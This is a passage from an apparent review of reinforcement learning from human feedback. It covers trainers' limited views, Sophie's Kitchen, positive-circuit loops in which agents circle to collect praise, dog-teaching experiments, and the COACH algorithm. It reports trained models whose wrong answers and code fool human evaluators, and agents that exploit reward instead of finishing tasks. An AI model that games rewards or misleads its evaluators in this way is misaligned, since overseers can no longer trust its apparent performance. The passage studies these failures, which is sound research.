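Cao and colleagues respond that volunteers did not simply follow the number. In comparisons like one they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. This is reasonable evidence that volunteers did not always choose the higher number, but it is weak evidence about close pairs, where a tiebreaker has the most influence. An experimenter could measure that influence by having a second group label the same pairs without the numbers.

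People in the delivery-van experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed displayed numbers without being told to. Their labels generally produced better reward functions than the control group's, although the two groups' results were equal with the largest training sets for one of the two formulas. A displayed score can therefore make an algorithm seem better at learning from people when the people are passing on information from the screen.

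In the window task, Cao and colleagues' method learned faster than a standard preference-learning algorithm. The display doesn't obviously explain this difference, provided volunteers used the same screen for both methods. But it weakens the conclusion that the method copes with noisy human feedback, since the displayed numbers may have removed some of the noise. Noise had a large effect in the researchers' simulations of a button-pressing task. With 10% of labels flipped at random, a conventional method succeeded in 16% of trials and theirs in up to 99%. With 15% flipped, the success rates fell to about 2% and 49%. Random flips also corrupt easy comparisons, though, so they probably do more damage than a volunteer who guesses on close ones.

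### When the trainer and the agent see different things

The trainer and the agent may also see different things. In MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH study, a wheeled robot learned from image features that its trainer could not see, so the trainer could not directly tell which situations looked alike to the robot.

Suppose a trainer praises a robot (+1) for driving forward on a clear floor and punishes it (−1) for driving forward when a low box is in the way. If the box doesn't affect the robot's image features, the learning algorithm treats both situations as the same state. When the two situations are equally common, the labels average to 0, so the robot learns nothing useful about driving forward, and the trainer's feedback looks inconsistent in the data even though the trainer followed the same rule throughout.

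Before blaming the trainer for inconsistent feedback, an experimenter can find moments with nearly identical features but opposite feedback, and watch the video to see what differed. Showing the trainer the robot's camera image during training may help, but it adds a second picture to watch, and an ordinary image may still not show which features the software extracts. Adding a sensor that detects the box solves the problem more directly, but it requires more equipment and creates a larger set of states to learn about.

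### Better views, and what they cost

In the cup example, a second camera would have to reveal more than a third of the hidden failures to bring the careless policy's average reward below the careful policy's 0.4. The careless policy averages 2u, where u is the share of trials with an unseen failure, so u would have to drop from 0.3 to less than 0.2. A live trainer would also have to divide their attention between two pictures, and the agent could still learn to fail where neither camera can see.

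Occasional full inspections are an alternative to a permanent second view. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on a partial view. The trainer could walk over to the shelf after randomly chosen trials and score what was there, but they would have to inspect more than a third of all trials for the careful policy to receive the higher reward. The inspections interrupt the session, but they also let the experimenter estimate how many failures the trainer normally misses.

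Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the algorithm instead of changing what people could see. They used simulated people and gave the algorithm those people's exact beliefs. The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of the four cases in which standard training failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. With real participants, the experimenter would first have to find out what each person assumes about the things they can't see.

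Allowing more time for each judgement reduces the number participants can make. A participant can make 20 judgements an hour at three minutes each, but only six at ten minutes each. Wen and colleagues' whole study took 150 hours of human work. An experimenter should pilot at least two time limits and compare the share of known failures that participants approve under each, because extra time is wasted if people still can't recognise the error.

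A replay from the same camera gives people more time to look but can't show what the camera missed, whereas waiting for the consequences can reveal it. *RLHS* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that letting evaluators see later outcomes generally reduces misalignment. As evaluators see further ahead, their choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who knows the full outcome, assuming they choose according to the standard formula. However, a live learner may have changed its behaviour by the time the delayed judgement arrives.

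Tools for checking answers are only as good as the checks people think to run. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programmers evaluating code could run any test they liked, but after training, some wrong programs passed every test their evaluator wrote. One passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the full benchmark. The experimenter should therefore write more checks than training uses and keep the extra ones for measuring performance.

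Asking people how confident they are takes only a moment, but it can't reveal errors they don't suspect. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after the model had been trained. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the student evaluators knew the problems were hard.

Payment can also distort the answers. The programmers earned $9 for a correct judgement with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". Someone who was guessing could expect $5 by claiming certainty, so admitting doubt cost them $3 on average. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against treating the ratings as probabilities. A payment that falls with the square of the error in the stated probability would reward honest doubt, but the experimenter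 needs to know the correct answers to calculate it.

For live training, a "can't see" button is a simpler option. If the trainer pressed it whenever the arm hid a fallen cup, and the software counted those trials as 0, the careless policy would receive 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and score lower than the careful one. This works only when the trainer notices that the view is blocked. A hidden failure would still receive a higher reward than a visible one, so the experimenter should inspect some of the "can't see" trials and score them by what happened.

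## Praise, guidance and the problem with maximising human reward

An algorithm may misinterpret trainers' signals even when the trainers can see everything and have time to judge it. Most early systems treated reward from a person exactly like programmed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people give reward in the way this approach requires.

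### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

The researchers built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen and asked 18 people to teach its simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, it must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give Sophie a reward of −1 and return it to the start.

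The trainer drags the mouse up to give a positive reward or down to give a negative one, with values between −1 and 1. Sophie keeps moving in the meantime. The trainer can also click on an object first to show that the reward is about that object. The algorithm treats these rewards like any others, and the researchers recorded the clicks only to learn what people were trying to communicate.

Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of an action's value after each step:

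Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The step size was α = 0.3 and the discount factor was γ = 0.75.

Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. All but one succeeded. A software error cut four sessions short, so some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the task.

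### Rewarding actions in advance

The instructions described the messages as feedback and told participants that they couldn't tell Sophie what to do, but many tried anyway. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their rewards attached to objects for the object Sophie had last used. As a stricter test, Thomaz and colleagues counted rewards for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving an empty bowl or tray there achieves nothing, so rewarding it only makes sense as a suggestion to use it next. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards, and many said in interviews that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should do.

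The interface may have encouraged this. The instructions compared clicking on an object to saying "this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to a past or a future action. The experiment is good evidence that people will use a pointing tool for guidance, but weaker evidence of how often trainers with two plain keys reward an action in advance.

If a trainer gives a reward to guide the next action, an algorithm that treats rewards as feedback on past actions will credit it to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just turned towards the shelf, all its value estimates are 0, and the trainer sends +1 for the bowl to mean "pick that up". The estimate for turning towards the shelf rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0. If this happens repeatedly, Sophie will learn to face the shelf without learning what to do there. The delay methods described earlier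 make the problem worse because they credit actions even further in the past.

### Giving more feedback as the robot learns

On average, participants gave 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session, and by the third, many people gave about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving feedback, as the museum visitors who trained Mario later seemed to do.

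They attribute the rise to a change in how participants understood the robot. A Q-learner often shows what it has learned only when it starts a new attempt, so Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps. Participants said they came to realise that their feedback was helping, even when Sophie didn't react immediately, and then gave more of it. But Sophie was also doing more things worth praising by then, and the study had no comparison group with a robot that failed to improve.

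Object rewards became less common over the session. Sophie may have needed less guidance by then, but many participants reported that these rewards didn't seem to be working. The participants were right, because the algorithm treated object rewards like any other reward.

Trainers give more feedback as training goes on, but a Q-learner benefits most from early rewards. To get more early feedback, an experimenter could tell trainers that the agent's progress may not show until its next attempt.

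### Why people praise more than they punish

On average, 69.8% of the rewards participants gave Sophie were positive. Sophie's improvement doesn't fully explain this, since Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have used praise to motivate Sophie as they would a child or a pet, and several said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped punishing Sophie because she showed no immediate reaction and seemed to ignore them.

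The researchers planned new versions of the game to test these ideas, with separate ways to send guidance and encouragement. The feedback channel stayed the same, but a trainer could now right-click on an object to mark it with a yellow square, as Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, shows. If the trainer did this while Sophie was about to act, the algorithm tried to choose an action involving that object. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises the results that Thomaz and Breazeal published in *Teachable robots* (2008):

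| Change to the game | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trainers can point to the next object | Sophie needs 39% fewer actions to learn the task |
| Sophie looks at objects for longer when it is uncertain | Trainers give more guidance when Sophie is uncertain and less when it isn't |
| Trainers can reward Sophie itself, separately from the state of the kitchen | Positive and negative rewards become more even |
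| Sophie reverses its last action after punishment, where possible | Sophie learns faster, and trainers feel less ignored |

A trainer who can point to the next object is partly choosing Sophie's actions, which alone should save time, so the guidance result doesn't necessarily mean that the rewards became easier to learn from. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a third group whose guidance clicks the software records but doesn't act on. If this group's rewards trained a better agent than rewards from people who had no guidance channel, the channel would have made the feedback clearer.

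The last two results fit both explanations of the positive bias. When people could praise the robot separately, the surplus of praise shrank, which suggests that some of it had been encouragement. Reversing an action gave punishment a visible effect, but it also returned Sophie to the situation before the mistake, so the faster learning may have come from the second chance rather than from better feedback.

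Knox and Stone checked how common the positive bias was in two earlier data sets, from 27 people who had taught agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained the Mountain Car agent. Of the 46 trainers, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. The positive trainers included eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game and in many cases averaged less than one.

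All 46 trainers had taught TAMER agents, which consider only the immediate reward. These agents can learn from feedback that is nearly all positive, as long as better actions receive more praise, so the trainers had little reason to change their feedback. Too much praise is a bigger problem for agents that add up future reward.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Suppose Kermitbot can walk around a loop in its maze and receive an average reward of 0.5 per step. If it never leaves the loop, its return is

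0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 50. If the 19 steps of the shortest route to the water also bring 0.5 each and the reward stops there, the route is worth

0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 8.7.

An agent that maximises its return will therefore keep circling. To make the route as attractive as the loop, the trainer would have to add a bonus to the last step. The bonus is 18 steps away, so its value at the start is multiplied by 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.83, and it would have to be (50 − 8.7) / 0.83, or about 49.5. With the usual 0.5, the total reward for that move would be 50. If each key press gives +1, the trainer would have to press the key 50 times for a move that lasts 0.8 seconds.

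| Discount factor γ | Value of the loop | Value of the 19-step route | Bonus needed on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 8.7 | 49.5 |
| 1 | Infinite | 9.5 | No finite bonus is enough |

Two presses of the reward key on the last step are enough at γ = 0.7, while the loop's total reward has no effect at γ = 0.

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It can arise even if the trainer doesn't approve of walking in circles. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the water and nothing for a step away. A robot that keeps alternating between the two averages 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of about 50 at γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the water earns +1 on each of 19 steps, for a discounted total of only 17.4. If the trainer instead gave −1 for every step away, the rewards and punishments would nearly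 cancel out, and alternating would total only about 0.5. The problem comes from praising progress more than punishing its reversal, which the positive bias makes likely.

Sophie's trainers faced the same risk. At γ = 0.75, a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 2, but the largest reward a trainer could send for the last step was 1. Nearly all of them succeeded anyway, perhaps because a Q-learner, unlike a program that plans ahead, has to enter a loop by chance before it can learn to repeat it, and a trainer who notices the loop can stop praising it.

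### Testing stored reward models in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone first used recorded feedback to test how the discount factor affects what an agent learns from human reward. They fitted a reward model to each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' logs, then trained new agents on each model with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts to reach the top of the hill, and the software ended any attempt that lasted 400 steps.

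At γ = 1, agents trained with each of the 19 models ended up with the worst possible performance, failing to reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. Yet with every model, the agents received more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched agents trained with five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went around in circuits. Most of the learning curves began well and then collapsed as the agents learned that avoiding the goal brought more reward.

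Because each reward model stayed the same while the discount factor changed, differences between trainers can't explain the pattern. But the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. Recorded feedback can't show whether trainers would notice the circling and correct it.

### Letting trainers respond to the agent

The live experiment used Kermitbot and its planning algorithm, VI-TAMER, which updates the value of every cell with TAMER's reward model Ĥ:

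V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over the four moves and s′ is the cell that each move leads to. The robot makes the move with the highest total.

Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five values of the discount factor γ. Training stopped after the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves. They excluded people who had given fewer than two signals per 100 moves, had taken part before or had incomplete records. This left 10 people at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1.

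Fewer robots learned the task at higher discount factors. The share that reached the water all five times was significantly lower at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.03), and the difference from γ = 0 was much clearer at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0.7 and γ = 0 was not significant. The groups were small, so the experiment doesn't establish the exact discount factor at which learning starts to get worse.

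The exclusions are unlikely to have produced this pattern. Three people were excluded at each of the two highest discount factors, and none at γ = 0. If some of them stopped giving feedback because the robot didn't seem to learn, excluding them removed failures and made the high discount factors look better than they were.

Trainers' feedback also differed between conditions. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more positive than negative reward. At γ = 0.7, five of the eight did, two gave more negative reward and one gave equal amounts. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave mainly negative reward. They may have adapted to a robot that responded only to punishment, as one participant at γ = 0.9 reported, or they may have seen more bad behaviour.

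Within each condition, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any robot that did. Bad behaviour alone can't explain this, because if feedback merely reflected performance, the robots that failed should have received the least praise. Positive circuits would produce the pattern that was observed.

Because the maze is small, the researchers could also search each trainer's final reward model for circuits directly. They found at least one circuit in 35 of the 42 models, including half of those from mainly negative trainers. A trainer can punish the robot often and still leave a loop with positive total reward. Other experimenters can check for this by computing the best policy for the learned reward model and seeing whether it reaches the goal. If it doesn't, the problem is the objective, and more training with the same feedback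 is unlikely to help.

### Letting the reward continue after the goal

The experiments described so far used an episodic task, in which each attempt ended at the goal and later reward did not count. A robot collecting praise therefore lost future reward by reaching the water. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing. The robot still returned to the start after reaching the water, but the algorithm now counted the reward it would earn on its next trip.

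Suppose again that every step brings 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and that the trainer adds a bonus of just 1 for reaching the water. In the episodic task, the direct route is worth 8.7 + 0.8 = 9.5, far less than the loop's 50. In the continuing task, the robot repeats the route and collects the bonus every 19 steps. The 0.5 per step is now worth 50 on the route as well, and the bonuses add

0.99¹⁸ / (1 − 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 4.8.

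The route is therefore worth 54.8, and the robot goes to the water. In general, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task with γ below 1, because every policy gains equally. In an episodic task, adding a positive amount favours policies that take longer to finish. A loop can still be better than the route in a continuing task if it gives more reward per step.

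The researchers repeated the live experiment with the continuing task and 25 people per condition, 20 to 23 of whom remained after exclusions. Success no longer fell steadily as the discount factor rose. It was highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within the limit, though the differences among discount factors below 1 were not significant. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of a far-sighted agent learning from live human reward alone.

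A far-sighted agent may also learn more about the goal. The researchers tested each robot that had learned the task from ten starting cells away from the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful robots found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the usual route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots found a way around, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. This partly overcomes the limitation of TAMER described earlier, that a model of which moves the trainer likes doesn't represent why the trainer likes them. However, robots with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, so some of the advantage could come from experience rather than planning.

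### When the continuing task doesn't help

VI-TAMER can update every cell because the maze has only 30. In larger tasks, an agent usually has to concentrate on states near its current one. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this restriction with a version of the algorithm that simulated paths of up to 40 steps from the robot's position and updated only the cells on those paths. With γ = 0.99 and the continuing task, the median number of moves robots needed to reach the water for the first time was 70 with the original algorithm and 250 with local updates.

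The researchers suspect that praise again caused the problem. All values started at 0, so a few positive rewards gave the cells near the robot higher values than cells it had never considered. The robot stayed where it had already received praise, so the trainer had no chance to reward it near the water. The local version also made fewer updates per move, but the researchers doubt this mattered much, because even four times as many updates would have let it search less than one step further in every direction.

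With local updates, where the agent updates only the states it passes through, making the task continuing brought no clear improvement over the episodic version. In Mountain Car, which also used local updates, the continuing version helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance still fell sharply above 0.9.

Starting with higher values for unknown cells would encourage exploration. But Knox and Stone warn that a robot that tries everything will ignore much of its trainer's feedback for a long time, which could frustrate the trainer. They suggest setting the initial values to an estimate of the average reward, but did not test this.

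In the final experiment, the researchers added a black pit that was closer to the start than the water and also sent the robot back. The continuing task with full planning again worked best. But in the episodic task, robots with local updates did better than robots with full planning, perhaps because they were worse at finding the positive circuits. When an objective rewards the wrong behaviour, a weaker algorithm can give better results, so comparing two algorithms under that objective may rank them in the wrong order.

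### Reward as a message

Knox and Stone showed that human reward often has positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that earn a net positive reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used these circuits in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* to investigate what people mean by their feedback. If people intend rewards as incentives for a learner that maximises reward, they should avoid creating positive circuits, or remove them once the learner exploits them. If people use rewards only to tell the learner that an action was right, they have no reason to worry about these circuits.

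The task was to teach a virtual dog to reach its house on a three-by-three grid. The dog started at the bottom left and had to go up twice and right twice, staying out of a garden that covered the four tiles at the bottom right. Most people would approve of the dog going up twice and then right. If the dog then goes down twice through the garden and left, it returns to the start. Four of these six moves are correct, including the last, which takes the dog out of the garden, and only the two downward moves are wrong. Someone who gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one therefore gives the dog a total reward of +2 for every trip around the loop.

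#### Judging single moves

In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the six-step loop totalled 1.20 on average. When asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Ho and colleagues used answers like these to decide what counted as profitable for each person, and found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit.

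This method does not require assuming that a treat is worth exactly one shock. The mixed scale could still have confused people, since a treat is a material reward while praise is a message. A second experiment with 80 people therefore separated the two, using either only physical consequences or only scolding and praise. In the two groups, 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 people created positive circuits.

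Participants did not favour praise overall: their feedback averaged −0.03, almost exactly neutral. They judged every possible move equally often, including all the wrong ones, whereas a live trainer mostly sees what the agent has learned to do. Positive circuits can therefore arise without a general bias towards praise, and the size of that bias probably depends on which moves people see.

#### Teaching a dog that improves

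People might start by praising every correct step and stop once the dog knows the way. In the next two experiments, participants taught one dog that seemed to learn but followed a script. After two game days of perfect performance, the script sent it around the loop. The 37 participants gave it an average total reward of 0.67, so the loop still earned the dog positive reward.

In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the total fell to 0.19, not significantly different from zero. People still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than before, by an average of about 0.43. Ho and colleagues point out that someone deliberately removing an incentive to circle could have done so at once. But the gradual decline shows that people's reward for a move changes over time, so an algorithm that assumes it is fixed will misinterpret their later feedback.

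#### Teaching a dog that exploits the reward

The last three experiments had 180 participants each and used dogs that really learned. Each participant trained one of six algorithms over ten game days, with at most ten moves a day. Two of the algorithms interpreted feedback as evidence about which move was correct, and four maximised reward. In one experiment the dogs sometimes made random moves, in another they never did, and in the third a virtual four-year-old replaced the dog.

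With all six algorithms, people taught the learner to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting it to the goal when the algorithm treated feedback as evidence. The learners that maximised reward often walked back and forth along the path, collecting praise without reaching the goal.

In simulations of the first of these experiments, all six algorithms eventually learned the task from teachers that punished wrong turns and saved their large reward for the house. Human participants didn't switch to such a strategy. They didn't reduce their rewards for correct steps on the path any more when the learner was exploiting those rewards than when it wasn't. In the first experiment, they also gave more reward to learners that planned ahead, which were especially good at exploiting rewards.

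Knox and Stone found that trainers gave mostly negative feedback at high discount factors, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings are possible if people punish a circling learner more often but still give the praise that keeps it circling. Knox and Stone's totals combined feedback on good and bad moves, and a circling robot makes many bad moves, while Ho and colleagues compared feedback on the same correct moves.

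#### Other explanations for the loops

The experiments give strong evidence that people don't design incentives for a far-sighted learner, but people may be reinforcing a learner they believe to be short-sighted. An owner who thinks a dog cares only about the next treat would also reward each correct step, and would see no danger in a loop. Asking participants how far ahead they thought the dog was planning would help separate these explanations.

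In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, which fits neither account well. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. An algorithm that treats every reward as a sign of a correct move would also misinterpret their feedback.

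The experiments in *Punishment* also support the communication account. People expected punishments that only conveyed a message to work as well as punishments that caused the recipient a loss.

### Changing the algorithm, the interface or the trainer

Researchers disagree about what to change when people's feedback doesn't fit the algorithm. Knox and Stone argue that designers should choose a learning objective that suits the reward people naturally give, because some algorithms may not suit human trainers even after instruction and practice. For current applications they recommend short-sighted learning, with a small discount factor, and they leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to further research. Ho and colleagues also favour changing the algorithm, but they would have it treat feedback as a signal about the right action. Loftin and colleagues had already built algorithms of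 this kind, including the one that infers what a trainer's silence means. Such algorithms don't add up praise, so they give the agent no special incentive to repeat a loop. COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage, is another way to stop praise for ordinary behaviour from accumulating.

If an agent learns only which moves people approve of, the trainer has to teach it any detour move by move, as with TAMER.

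Thomaz puts more emphasis on the interaction and argues that people should be able to guide the agent and see what it is unsure about. The researchers say that agents designed around these habits learned more quickly and effectively in MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*. Extra channels can carry information that a single number can't, such as which object to use next. But they don't remove positive circuits, so an agent with γ = 0.99 will still prefer a rewarding loop if its trainer keeps praising each correct step. More channels also give participants more to learn and make the results harder to compare with those of two-key studies.

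Teaching people to give better incentives is the least tested option. The simulated teachers in the dog experiments show that a suitable strategy exists, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people can learn to judge by an unfamiliar rule. But a simple rule may work in only one kind of task. For example, giving only punishment works in an episodic maze where reaching the water is the only way to end the episode, because the robot hurries there to end the punishment. If the maze also has a pit five steps from the start and the water is 19 steps away, the robot will learn to jump into the pit.

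For short sessions with inexperienced trainers, the evidence favours changing the algorithm. Participants in the dog experiments kept using their strategy even as they saw it fail for up to ten game days, but an algorithm that interpreted their feedback differently could learn from them without further instruction. A guidance channel is useful for teaching a task quickly, but it complicates a study of evaluative feedback because some of the learning then comes from directions.

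A far-sighted objective is worth trying when the agent must cope with changes in its surroundings and the task is small enough to plan through completely. In that case, an experimenter could also test whether a lesson helps trainers. One group would watch an agent go in circles to collect praise and learn why it does so, while a second group would spend the same time on ordinary practice. If the first group then gave less reward for intermediate correct steps and more for reaching the goal, and its agents finished the task more often, the persistence that Ho and colleagues observed would be at least partly due to trainers' lack of information about the learner.

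## Feedback that changes as the agent changes

Ho and colleagues saw people praise a dog less once it knew its route, which suggests that people judge a move partly by what the learner has done before. The experiment behind COACH, the algorithm that interprets feedback as an advantage, tested this directly.

### The same step after bad, passable and good behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green tiles. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, where zero meant doing nothing and other points were labelled as treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock.

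The dog made the trip three times. Its first two trips were both bad, both alright or both good, depending on the participant's group. On the third trip, the dog took the alright route in every group. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that trip, a step that was identical for everyone.

| First two trips | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
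| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

All three results differed significantly from zero. The group with the bad dog also differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ from each other. Fatigue can't explain this, because everyone judged the step at the same point in a short session.

However, the experimenters had told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and had shown them examples of each behaviour. This made it easy to see the third trip as better or worse than a known level. A live trainer has to work out the agent's level by watching it, and may not think in levels at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can judge a move against the agent's past behaviour, but it may overstate how strongly they do so without prompting. Repeating it without the labels and examples would show how much they mattered.

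### Why an advantage fits most of the pattern

An action's advantage, Q − V, changes when the policy changes. Suppose a dog has three possible actions with Q values of 2, 5 and 8, and behaves perfectly everywhere else. If it nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = +3. If it nearly always takes the best action, V is about 8 and the middle action's advantage falls to about 5 − 8 = −3.

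| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 2 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Middle action | 5 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Best action | 8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback allows three useful training strategies. Trainers can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it later. They can give stronger feedback for bigger improvements. They can also stop praising an action once it has become a habit, which saves effort and means training doesn't need a separate end.

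The feedback from the group with the alright dog looks less like an advantage. Their dog did what it had done twice before, so the step had an advantage of about zero, but they gave it the most negative feedback of any group. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, which an advantage doesn't measure. The results therefore don't establish that people report advantages. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the experiment as showing that trainers reward improvement relative to the learner's current competence, and concludes that an advantage represents such feedback better than a reward does. This account fits the group with the bad dog better than the group with the alright one.

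### How COACH learns

COACH is based on a family of algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second component that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and the actor changes accordingly. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. After each action, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

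where α is the step size, f is the feedback, π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which θ would have to move to raise that probability fastest. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that rare actions get fewer chances to receive feedback.

Suppose Kermitbot has a score for each of its four moves in a cell, all 0 at first, and converts them to probabilities with the same exponential formula used for comparisons. The fraction in the update is then 1 minus the move's probability for the move it made, and the negative of the move's probability for each of the others. With α = 0.2, if the robot goes right and the trainer gives +1, the score for going right rises by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and the other three each fall by 0.05. This raises the probability of going right from 25% to 29%. Feedback of −1 would lower it to 21%, and silence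 would leave it unchanged.

If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates follow the gradient of the expected return on average, and the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Adding the same amount to the feedback for every move in a cell doesn't change the average update. A trainer who is equally generous about all moves therefore does no harm in the long run, though in a short session the first few moves to receive praise may become habits by chance.

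The guarantee requires the trainer to know what the agent's policy would achieve. As MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, the trainer can't observe the policy directly and has to estimate it from the agent's actions. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have focused more on how agents learn from feedback than on whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy.

### Teaching a robot in under two minutes

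Real-time COACH, the version for fast-moving robots, does the following at every step:

1. It chooses an action from the current policy, and the robot carries it out.
2. It adds up the feedback that has just arrived.
3. It looks back d steps and adds the gradient for that earlier action to one or more eligibility traces, after shrinking each trace by its own factor λ.
4. It changes the policy in the direction of one trace, multiplied by the feedback. The trainer's choice of button determines which trace it uses.

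MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on their wheeled robot, with a delay of six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Buttons worth +1 and −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, whose weight halves in about 0.45 seconds. A button worth +4 used a trace with λ = 0.9999, whose weight takes almost four minutes to halve. Because each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, a +4 credited nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

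The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it. To teach one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but did not learn this one or how to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

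TAMER also forgot earlier training in a way that shows how it differs from COACH. The trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught the robot to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower rating for staying still, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below that for driving forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

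This demonstration provides little evidence about inexperienced trainers because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the strategies it supports.

### When the feedback isn't an advantage

Shah and colleagues analysed what COACH learns from three kinds of trainer feedback: the immediate task reward, a signal of 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other, and the advantage. They accepted the original convergence argument for advantages but showed that COACH can settle on a poor policy with the other two, because it does not use the discount factor.

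In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for an immediate 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but an algorithm that behaves as if γ = 1 values left at 14 and goes left. The shrinking factor λ can reduce the influence of later rewards, but it doesn't give extra weight to early decisions in an episode, which the discounted objective also requires.

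Shah and colleagues' variant, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies the update at step t of each episode by γᵗ. It starts a new trace in every episode and doesn't shrink it. They prove that, on average, its updates follow the gradient of the discounted return for all three kinds of feedback. The policy therefore reaches a local optimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but some changes would still help), which may not be the best policy.

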